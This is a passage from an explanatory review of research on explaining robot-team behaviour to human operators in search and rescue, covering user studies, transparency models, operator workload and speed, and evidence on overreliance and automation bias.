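At the end of each trial, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities: understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust. In both 2022 and 2026, they rated the new summaries significantly higher only on completeness. In 2022 they rated the animation slightly higher on average for understanding, reliability and trust, although they answered half as many questions correctly with it. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants liked to watch the robots move. In 2026 participants learned how accurate they had been before they gave their ratings, and they still rated the two displays about equally on the other six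 qualities.

The answers to questions did better, with participants rating the filtered answers of 2022 and the "may" answers of 2026 significantly higher on all seven qualities.

For 2023 the paper reports significant improvements in understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability. The results for understanding and detail are doubtful, because the paper gives *Z* = −1.6 for both. In a standard two-sided test, that corresponds to a *p* of about 0.11, which is above the reported limits of 0.05 and 0.01. The *Z* values for satisfaction (−2.2) and actionability (−2.0) do pass the usual threshold of 1.96 in absolute value.

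Participants' ratings of completeness did not differ significantly in the 2023 study, even though the baseline explanations left out reasons that people needed. Boggess and colleagues note that participants did not know how many faults a plan had, so they could not tell when an explanation omitted some. Operators would usually be in the same position, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether an explanation contains what they need.

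Two of the labels also imply more than the questionnaire measured. "Actionable" meant that the explanations "help me know how to answer the questions", so a high rating does not show that anyone could act on them in a mission. The "trust" item was about whether the explanations let people know how trustworthy the robots are. A person who learned from a good explanation that the robots are unreliable should give it a high score, so the rating does not measure how much people trusted the team.

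### Time

The 2026 surveys recorded how long people took to answer each question. Boggess and colleagues found that the summaries made people faster only in some cases, such as on questions about likelihood. In the survey on answers, participants who were also given "may" conditions got more questions right in about the same time, even though they had more to read.

The survey response times do not show that operators would decide faster. They cover reading the explanation and choosing an option, whereas an operator also has to notice the problem, weigh the alternatives and give an order. Participants earned their bonus for accuracy, not speed, and none of the three papers mentions a time limit, so people had little reason to hurry. The 2022 and 2023 papers do not compare response times, so the 2022 paper's remark about a quick glance at the chart is untested.

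### What the design can establish

In the surveys, people extracted information from these displays more accurately than from the baselines. Each person used both methods in random order, so differences in ability between people cannot explain the results.

Without a group that received no explanation, though, the surveys cannot show how much an explanation adds to seeing the robots and the map. *State2Explanation* (2023), a study of single agents that play games, had participants play before and after watching an expert program, and one group received no explanations. The study could therefore measure whether the explanations improved people's own play.

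Participants in the team surveys also had the explanation in front of them while they answered, and some questions were close to reading comprehension. In the sample "what" question from 2022, the explanation was that robot III is most likely to move when it does not detect the victim, and participants chose what robot III would most likely do on a map. In *RACCER* (2023), which also concerns single agents, people first studied ten situations and then predicted the agent's actions in ten more without seeing the explanations. They were closer to the position of an operator who has to remember a summary read before the mission.

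No participant ran a mission, sent a crew or overruled a robot, and they lost at most a bonus for a wrong answer. When Fernandes and Sardinha had people work with an agent in real time, explanations made no significant difference to performance, though the task and the kind of explanation were different.

The surveys also did not require participants to notice that something was odd or decide what to ask. In 2023 Boggess and colleagues prepared the questions and explanations in advance so that everyone would judge the same ones, which makes the comparison fair. Participants also had little reason to doubt what they read, because the survey questions began with phrases such as "based on the explanation" and the bonus rewarded people for applying it. An operator may have to recognise that an explanation no longer fits what the robots are doing, and these surveys did not test that skill.

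Most participants were young. In 2022, 76 of the 116 were between 18 and 24 and only nine were over 34, and the average age in the later surveys was between 22 and 24. An experienced fire officer might find the displays easier to read because the tasks are familiar, or might misread them by assuming that robots divide the work as a human crew would. The surveys don't show which is more likely.

### Why start with understanding

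There is good reason to measure users' understanding first. Boggess attributes misunderstanding and misuse to users not knowing when or why agents act. An operator who wrongly believes that one robot can rescue a victim alone will plan badly however good the controls are, so operators need to understand the team to make good decisions about it, except by luck.

A first study can also isolate it. The result of a mission depends on the robots' skill, the available crews, the operator's experience and chance, so researchers could not tell from a disappointing result whether the explanation was at fault. A survey removes most of these influences and costs little. Many researchers had not run any user study. In 2022 Boggess and colleagues cited a review that identified this lack as a major limitation of research on explaining reinforcement learning. Boggess told AIhub that testing with people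 is necessary to show that an explanation is "actually usable and helpful", and is sometimes much harder than building the system.

The surveys worked as a first test. People given the unfiltered answers scored no better than guessing, and those given the one-fault explanations scored worse than guessing, so a simulated disaster isn't needed to reject either. The summaries for robots with separate policies passed, but people still got 29% of answers wrong under easy conditions. Operators reading them during an emergency will probably make more mistakes than that, unless practice makes up for the difference.

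## What experiments with operators found about speed, accuracy and workload

People who took the surveys on team explanations had no time limit and nothing else to monitor. In other experiments, participants chose vehicles, checked drones' video or moved objects with robots, usually with a time limit. None of these experiments used Boggess and colleagues' summaries and answers, but they show how explanations affect people who are also doing a task.

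Many of the displays in these experiments combine advice, such as "send vehicle 1", with an explanation of the reasons for it, such as "rain will slow vehicle 2". Operators can follow good advice without understanding it, so when a display gives both, better decisions may be due entirely to the advice.

### Plan, reasons and outcome

Designers often follow a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. It has three levels, shown here with the small rescue mission:

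- **Level 1, the plan:** The drone will go to the fire after the ground vehicles clear the obstacle.
- **Level 2, the reasons:** The obstacle blocks the way.
- **Level 3, the expected outcome and its uncertainty:** The drone should reach the fire in four minutes, or later if the smoke spreads.

The levels add up, so experiments usually compare level 1 alone with levels 1 and 2, or with all three.

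A policy summary for a robot team gives mostly level 1 information. Answers to "when" and "why not" questions come closer to level 2, although they describe the conditions under which the robots have acted, not their reasons. Neither covers level 3, so experiments with all three levels test more information than these explanations provide.

### Choosing between two vehicles

In one group of experiments, a person manages several unmanned vehicles with a program that recommends plans. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants sent vehicles of different types on missions, and the program offered a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), fuller information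 helped people use the program's advice more accurately without slowing them down or raising their workload.

The 2024 experiment used a similar task with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, and a program recommended one of them. The recommendation was right 75% of the time. The best choice depended on travel time, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and fuel, each weighted by a percentage. Symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that changed one of these figures.

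Invented figures and a simple weighted sum show the work involved. Lower scores are better.

| Vehicle | Time (45%) | Ease of spotting (45%) | Fuel (10%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 23.50 |
| Vehicle 2, dry | 30 | 15 | 20 | 22.25 |
| Vehicle 2, in rain | 36 | 15 | 20 | 24.95 |

Rain on vehicle 2's route makes vehicle 1 the better choice. If the program overlooked the rain, a student would have to notice the symbol, correct the travel time and redo the sum to find the error.

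For half the missions, the display showed only how the program weighed the three qualities. For the other half, it also listed the conditions the program had considered and their projected effect on both vehicles. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and rated their workload lower. They had more to read, but the extra information probably saved them much of the arithmetic. The advice came from the same program in both halves, so the improvements came from the fuller explanation.

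Overall accuracy can rise even as people become worse at catching errors. Suppose a display leads people to accept ten more of every hundred correct recommendations and ten more of every hundred wrong ones. Over 100 missions with 75% correct advice, they would gain 7.5 right choices and lose 2.5, raising accuracy by five percentage points. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, two earlier experiments of this kind found that people gained more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice.

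The students in one group also saw a label showing whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload. When the program was less confident, students rejected more advice, both right and wrong, took longer and felt a heavier workload. The labels changed how much they relied on the program but did not help them tell its good advice from its bad.

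The 2024 paper cites reviews, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues, that associate fuller information with more accurate use of automation and no increase in time or workload. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships to avoid collisions and running aground. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

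The students in the vehicle task completed one mission before the next began, but an operator with several robots may have to read about one while another needs help.

### Several drones reporting at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied a display of four drones searching for a person. When a drone changed its behaviour, the display explained why, for example that it was flying lower and slower because of mist. An early version explained everything in detail, and 83% of the 26 students who tried it could not understand or check all the events happening at once.

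The researchers then shortened the explanations and placed them next to each drone on the map, adding detail only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. They showed each of 78 online workers one recorded clip of about 90 seconds and asked what had happened. The workers also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| Events in the clip | Viewers aware of every drone action | Median workload |
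|---|---|---|
| One: a drone mistakes an object for a person | 87.5% | 66 |
| One: a drone correctly detects mist | 100% | 72.5 |
| Two, one of them false, with short explanations | 64% | 86 |
| Two, one of them false, with detailed explanations | 48% | 84.5 |
| Two, both real | 70% | 74 |

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded from the third and fourth clips that short explanations work better when events coincide. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small. Seventy-eight people over five clips averages about 16 per clip, so a gap of 16 percentage points would amount to two or three people.

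Workload rose with the number of events but not with the amount of explanation, since workload ratings were almost the same for the short and detailed versions. The clip with two real events was less demanding, which the researchers attribute to viewers not having to shift attention from the map to the drones' video. Checking a report against the video may therefore have taken more effort than reading it. No group watched a clip without explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations increased or reduced workload.

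Viewers complained most often of "things happening too fast", mostly in the clips with two events. They could correctly report four details on average, regardless of the number of events, and the researchers recommend showing no more than four. Participants watched recordings and controlled nothing, so the study did not test whether better-informed viewers would act sooner or more wisely.

The extra detail in the vehicle task helped, as it concerned the choice the student had to make. The extra detail about the drones may have hindered viewers. Much of it described changes in altitude and speed, which they did not need in order to know that a drone had found someone. Only 25% of those who saw the detailed version noticed that the drone had switched from searching to following the person.

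*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which workload also rose with the number of agents, while greater transparency lowered workload and improved performance. One of the two agents was an assistant that helps operators assign unmanned vehicles.

In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had eighteen students work in pairs, each pair with nine physical robots, to move six objects to a goal area within eight minutes. The students gave orders through a tablet that drew virtual objects over the camera picture. Depending on the round, the tablet showed no status information (the baseline), labels on the robots, panels at the edge of the screen, or both labels and panels.

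Participants reported the most effort without feedback and the least with both kinds. Frustration was also highest without feedback, but lowest with the edge panels alone. Mental demand, time pressure and the other two workload scales did not differ significantly. The two significant results each had *p* = 0.027, and neither would pass a strict correction for testing six scales, which requires a *p* below about 0.008. The safer conclusion is that the added information did not make the work feel harder. The displays showed what robots and teammates were doing, such as "idle" or "error", but little about why.

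### Advice without reasons

An advising agent can improve a search without explaining the drones' behavior. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent. One person supervises six simulated drones that scan a town for missing people. The operator confirms or rejects possible sightings, deals with malfunctioning drones, and adjusts settings such as altitude and the confidence a drone needs before it raises an alert.

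The agent recommends up to three actions at a time, and it learned which ones to recommend as follows:

1. The researchers recorded people doing the search without help.
2. A program made about 1,000 artificial runs by changing some of the recorded actions and simulating what followed, including how quickly and accurately that person usually worked.
3. A machine-learning model learned from all the runs to predict the long-term value of each action, using measures such as the number of targets found and the area searched.
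4. During a mission, the agent scores the actions currently available and shows those with the highest predicted value.

Each participant completed four 20-minute searches, two with the agent and two without. With the agent, they found 20% more targets (one-sided *p* = 0.04) and searched 26% more of the area (*p* = 0.002). In a two-sided test, *p* for the increase in targets would be about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Rated workload was almost the same, 57.5 with the agent and 58.9 without.

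The agent seems to have helped partly by reminding operators of options they neglected. On average, operators changed the search settings 6.75 times with the agent, including 4.25 changes directly from its advice, and 2.25 times without it. They may never have learned why a lower altitude or a higher threshold was better.

Even short advice has to arrive in time. The agent needed a few seconds to update its list, and Barr and colleagues think this is why operators handled many alerts before it recommended them. In an earlier version, the recommendations were in a separate tab from the drones' alerts, and operators who felt pressed by the alerts often missed the recommendations.

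Barr and colleagues describe their agent as a complement to displays that help operators understand the drones, and they cite the team explanations of Boggess and colleagues as an example of such work. Their experiment doesn't show that explanations would produce the same gains. A display that adds a recommendation and its reasons to a bare map may improve performance, but only a comparison with the recommendation alone would show what the reasons contributed. The taxi experiment by Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues kept the same adviser and changed the explanations, so the time players saved can be attributed to the new explanation format.

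### Explanations that bring the operator in

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) found in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* that explanations made people intervene more. They had 72 people search a simulated burning building with a robot. Some situations required a decision, such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim. The robot rated how morally sensitive each decision was and kept the less sensitive ones for itself. Participants could take a decision back from the robot at any time.

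For sending in a rescuer, the rating *M* came from a formula based on a survey of 54 people:

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*C* − 0.48*D*

*R* is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. *C* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire; otherwise they are 0. Each participant worked with two robots. The cautious one handed over decisions rated above 3.5, and the more independent one only those above 5.0. If the building is too hot and the victim is near the fire, the ratings are:

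| Minutes until collapse | Rating *M* | Cautious robot | Independent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.99 | decides itself | decides itself |
| 30 | 4.49 | asks the person | decides itself |
| 10 | 5.49 | asks the person | asks the person |

One group saw only the situation, the options, the rating and who would decide. Another also saw how much each factor contributed to the rating, and the last group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took decisions back more often than the other groups, although the overall link between explanation type and interventions was weak (Cramér's *V* = 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1).

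The explanations did not affect how many victims people rescued, but the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement because the researchers had designed the task to be achievable and most participants rescued everyone. It shows that giving a reason can change who makes a decision, but not that it improves the decision. Taking a decision back also adds to the operator's workload, which is desirable if the decision needs a person but unnecessary if the robot would have handled it well. The researchers had also written the consequences by hand before the study, which would be difficult for an unfamiliar disaster site.

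Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference in the robots' behaviour, although the cautious robot passed 71% of decisions to them and the independent one 19%. Explaining each decision as it came up did not reliably give people an overall picture of the robot, which is what a policy summary is meant to provide.

### Hundreds of robots

An operator cannot read an explanation for every robot in a very large group. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), one person supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group chose a new base the way a bee colony chooses a nest. Some drones scouted sites and reported back on their quality, and support gradually built up for one site. The operator could influence the choice and had to prevent two groups from moving to the same site.

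In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people performed better with a display that represented each group as a whole than with one that drew every drone. The group display also reduced the differences between people with different abilities. The 2020 study tested both displays with two decision methods for the drones, and no combination was best on every measure.

The drones' decision method also involved a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Good sites far from the base are at a disadvantage because drones take longer to report on them. A method that corrects for this was slower without an operator, but 57% more accurate on hard choices than one that used only a site's quality. An operator who saw only that a group was undecided might push it towards the nearest site and lose that accuracy. A short message that the group is still comparing distant sites could prevent this.

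Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which swarms needed an operator's help in places with many obstacles and narrow passages, but performance fell when the operator intervened so much that the automation had no chance to work. When operators are inclined to intervene too much, an explanation could save time by giving them a reason not to act.

### Language models that plan for the team

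Recent systems use a language model to turn an operator's wishes into a plan for several robots. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one with ten drone operators, three of them novices, who used three drones in simulated disaster areas. The operator speaks or draws on the picture, and the system proposes a plan with a short summary. The operator can also check the full reasoning and program code, and no drone moves until the operator approves. Compared with traditional command interfaces, completion time fell by 64%, rated workload fell by 43%, and the success rate rose by 7%.

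*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with formal rules about task order, which prevented the model from, for example, putting a task before one it depends on. Eighteen volunteers planned missions with the system and by hand. The 15 without professional experience took 48 seconds per plan with the system and 101 by hand. Average plan quality for experts and non-experts rose from 7.9 to 9.0. The effect on stress is less clear, because the abstract reports a 49% fall in physiological stress, while the results section gives 49% as the fall in workload questionnaire scores and about 11% as the fall in stress.

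These savings came from letting software do work that people had done by hand. Neither experiment varied only the explanation of the plan, so a bare proposal with an "approve" button might have saved as much time. But such a proposal would be harder to check, and checking improved the results in one system. When Chen and colleagues removed human verification from their system, the average quality of its plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from 98 to 57. Planning time also fell, from 15.2 seconds to 2.5, but removing any one of the other components they tested made planning about as fast, so the difference does not measure how long people took to check a plan.

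### Paying for accuracy with seconds

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which errors and slow decisions both added to mission time. Online participants searched 15 buildings in each of three missions and had to finish as fast as possible. A robot checked each building for gunmen, who were present half the time, and advised the participants, who then chose light or heavy armour before entering. The advice was right 70% of the time, but participants were not told this.

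| Choice | Search time without gunmen | Search time with gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 seconds | 23 seconds, including 20 to recover from injury |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

The robot explained its advice at three levels of detail, one for each mission. It gave either a plain report, the report with a bar showing the danger it had measured, or the report and bar with seven thermal images from inside the building.

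The rules of the game limit how much an explanation can help. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following that advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A person who always follows the robot therefore averages 8 seconds per building, compared with 7 for always wearing heavy armour and 5 for always choosing correctly.

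Even perfect use of the thermal images can thus save at most 3 seconds per building for a person who would otherwise follow the robot, and 2 for one who would otherwise play it safe. Anyone who takes longer than that to examine the images finishes later than they would have without them. With a recovery time of two minutes, the average for someone who always follows the robot would rise to 23 seconds, and perfect use of the images would save 18. It would still save the cautious person only 2, so the value of an explanation depends on what its reader would have done without it.

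Akash and colleagues used data from 196 participants to model how trust and workload change from one building to the next. Response times in the model average 0.7 seconds when workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high. That 2.3-second difference alone would cancel out all the time the images could save the cautious person.

In the model, the effect of more detail depended on a person's current workload. People with low workload usually became more likely to move to high workload as detail increased. People whose workload was already high were most likely to stay there with the thermal images. They were also more likely to stay there with the plain report than with the danger bar, perhaps because the report left them unsure what to do. Akash and colleagues propose that a system should adjust the detail to the person's current state. But they inferred workload only from response times,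 so their model cannot distinguish an overloaded person from one calmly studying the pictures.

### When an explanation saves time

A single condition can combine these effects. An explanation saves time overall if

*r* < *s* + *d* × *L*

where *r* is the time it takes to read, *s* is the time it spares the operator in working things out, *d* is how much it lowers the probability of a wrong decision, and *L* is the time a wrong decision costs.

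In the vehicle task, students decided faster with the fuller explanation, so *s* was greater than *r* even before counting the errors they avoided. Explanations are most likely to save time when they replace a calculation or a search through several screens that the operator would otherwise have to do. When they add facts that the decision does not need, as with the changes in the drones' altitude and speed, *s* and *d* are close to zero and any time spent reading is lost.

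In many cases between these extremes, the result depends on how much time an error would waste. Suppose the fire in the small mission is spreading, and the operator needs 15 seconds to read why the robots have not reached it before deciding whether to send a crew round the wall. A wrong decision would waste four minutes. If the explanation lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 30% to 20%, it saves 24 seconds on average and is worth reading. If it lowers the chance only to 25%, it saves 12 seconds on average, which is less than the time needed to read it.

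Reading an explanation also delays everything else that needs the operator's attention. If four robots report at once and each report takes 15 seconds to read, the operator reaches the last one after 45 seconds. If each takes 4 seconds, the delay is 12 seconds. An explanation that saves time on a quiet mission can therefore lose time on a busy one, which is a reason to show one line first and give the reasons on request. Reading explanations before the mission doesn't cause this delay, so even a small reduction in errors can justify it.

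## Whether explanations prevent misuse or encourage it

An operator who acts quickly on an explanation may have understood the situation or may have stopped checking it. Either way, the operator saves time, but an explanation that stops people from checking makes misuse worse. Reducing misuse is one of the reasons Boggess gives for explaining robot teams.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out the usual vocabulary in a 1997 article. *Use* is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make poor decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine.

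In the small rescue mission, an operator misuses the team by leaving it to deal with a fire it can't reach in time. It is disuse to send a human crew into the smoke to do what the drone would have done safely. It is abuse for a manager to put one operator in charge of 19 robots because the robots now come with explanations. This will probably lead to misuse, since nobody can check 19 robots at once.

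False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a robot's gas sensor detects every leak but also sounds an alarm in 5% of safe rooms, and one room in a hundred has a leak. In 1,000 rooms it will give 10 true alarms and about 50 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms will be right about five times out of six, but will miss a real leak the other time.

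None of these terms refers to deliberate harm. An operator who trusts a robot too much is trying to do the job properly, whereas "misuse" in debates about AI policy often means using a system to attack or defraud people.

Researchers usually measure misuse as overreliance, the share of a system's wrong recommendations that people accept. A major cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, automation bias has harmed users and bystanders, with consequences ranging from false legal accusations to death.

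### Why explanations should help

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging how useful automation is among the causes of misuse. Explanations can correct such misjudgments. For example, an operator who has read that a rescue needs both a drone and a ground vehicle is less likely to rely on the drone alone.

There is some evidence that people perform better with an AI system when they understand its strengths and weaknesses, even if the system is no more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in 2019.

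"May" conditions could help in a different way, by marking where not to rely on the team. But a "may" can act like a false alarm. If a rescue never depended on the fire being out, an operator who held the robots back until it was out would delay the rescue for nothing. After several such delays, the operator might ignore every "may", including one that matters.

The surveys of team explanations did not measure reliance. However, the 2023 explanations that identified only one fault led people to approve faulty plans, which shows how an incomplete explanation could cause misuse.

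### Why explanations might make it worse

An explanation also gives an operator a reason to agree. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), which proposes ways to manage trust in search-and-rescue teams, recommends briefing people before a mission on how a robot makes decisions. According to the paper, the briefing would make them more confident in the robot, and transparency is a way to avoid trusting a robot too much or too little. To do both, the briefing would have to include the robots' failures.

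Fluent written explanations are a particular risk. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had ChatGPT explain why a hotel review was genuine or fake. They point out that it could produce an explanation for either verdict on the same review, so a good-sounding explanation was no evidence that the verdict was right.

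As with the advice about vehicles, overall accuracy can rise without people getting better at catching errors. Suppose a robot team proposes 100 plans, of which 90 are sound, and an operator without explanations accepts 80% of both the sound and the unsound ones. A merely persuasive explanation raises acceptance of both to 95%. An explanation that helps the operator tell the plans apart raises acceptance of sound plans to 95% and lowers acceptance of unsound ones to 30%.

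| Display | Sound plans accepted, of 90 | Unsound plans accepted, of 10 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 8 | 74 |
| Persuasive explanation | 85.5 | 9.5 | 86 |
| Explanation that helps tell plans apart | 85.5 | 3 | 92.5 |

Whether the persuasive explanation helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With it, operators accept 13.5 more sound plans and 1.5 more unsound ones, a ratio of nine to one. It does more harm than good if carrying out an unsound plan is more than nine times as harmful as refusing a sound one. In a warehouse, a bad plan might waste a few minutes, about the same as a needless refusal. In a burning building, a bad plan could kill someone, while a needless refusal might only mean that the operator has to choose another plan.

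### Reasons that persuade

Early experiments with explanations came closer to the persuasive case. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), online workers judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answered questions from a law school admission test. The workers saw an AI recommendation with its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short written argument. The researchers chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so that neither was clearly the better one to follow.

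On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

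Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both the AI's preferred answer and the runner-up when its confidence was low. People agreed less often with those recommendations, as a designer would want, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that workers still had to spot the cases in which the AI was confident and wrong, where the display gave no warning. A robot team could present a similar hazard if it behaved the same way in every simulation but the real building differed from the simulated one.

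### Making people think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two main groups. One gets people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and judge how reliable it is.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of getting people to think for themselves. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements in terms of their carbohydrate content and flavour. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to ask for them, make their own decision before seeing them, or wait 30 seconds, three designs the researchers call cognitive forcing.

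| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient | no AI to follow | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but did not remove it, and people working alone did best on the questions the AI got wrong. Across all questions, people found the ingredient 42% of the time when working alone, 56% with immediate explanations and 57% with cognitive forcing. No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations or the suggestions misled people.

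A thirty-second delay before each explanation would be intolerable during a fire, but asking the operator to choose robots before seeing the team's plan may take only a moment. A display could ask which robots the operator would send to the victim, then show the plan. If the operator's choice differs from the plan, the operator has a reason to look more closely.

### Making mistakes easy to see

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier, and do little otherwise.

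One experiment used mazes with four possible exits and an AI that suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

The highlighted route made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, with 50 cells on each side, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information but did not help in mazes of any size, because tracing them through the maze took about as much effort as they saved.

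In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could well be a few per cent. The direction of the result is plausible, since a person who can see that a route goes through a wall has no reason to take it.

Explanations of robot teams seldom make mistakes so visible. An operator can check the answer "the drone rescues the victim when it and a ground vehicle detect the victim" if the map shows both robots. The operator can't check a chart of the usual order of tasks until the robots depart from it. If an explanation is wrong because a designer left out a feature, the map may not reveal the error.

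A display could copy the blue route by comparing each condition in an answer with the current state of the mission. If no ground vehicle were near the victim, that part of the answer would turn red, showing the operator directly that the rescue is not about to happen. The display would need live data from the robots.

### Agreement is not proof

More recent work has measured acceptance of good and bad advice separately, and the results still look more like persuasion than better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

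For every 100 recommendations, people with explanations accepted about 3.5 more correct ones and 0.6 more wrong ones than people without them. Their decisions were better on average, but they were no better at catching the AI's errors. An operator can benefit from such explanations as long as the robots are usually right and their mistakes do little harm.

The system also assessed each car twice, once from photographs and once from its specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. When the assessments agreed, people who could see this accepted more of the correct advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, seeing the disagreement made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate in both cases.

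Both assessments came from the same AI model, so they could share the same mistakes. Operators of robot teams face a similar problem. A summary of the mission and an answer to a "when" question may agree because one program derived both from the same simulations. Two robots that trained together may also make the same wrong assumption about a staircase. An operator who took either agreement as confirmation would count one piece of evidence twice. A thermal camera or a firefighter's report would be a better check because it doesn't depend on the simulations.

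Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability. The second suggestion matters because participants could not tell whether a disagreement was a warning. A message that two robots' logs conflict should likewise explain whether such a conflict usually means a broken sensor or is a normal effect of delayed radio messages.

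The wider evidence is also discouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Another analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further on average. Averages over such different tasks may hide cases like the large mazes, where the right display helped.

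Underuse can be a larger problem than overreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people who answered questions together with a computer missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it and let it mislead them in 1.7%. A warning that made everyone more suspicious of the computer could easily have done more harm than good in that setting.

*Adjust for Trust* proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, to reduce disuse without increasing misuse. But an operator's trust is hard to measure during a mission. A system might infer it from how often the operator overrules the robots, but the operator may have good reasons for overruling them, and more persuasion would then be the wrong response.

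### Experts with ten seconds

Most participants in these experiments were online workers, who may defer more easily than professionals. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

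Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert moved the estimate across the threshold in the direction of the AI's advice. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38.

The experts' average error still fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Advice can improve most estimates a little while pushing some across a threshold that decides a patient's treatment. Rescue operators face similar thresholds, such as when they must decide whether to send in a crew.

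No group made both estimates without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and one person's estimate may also vary over two weeks, so some of the 67 changes might have happened anyway.

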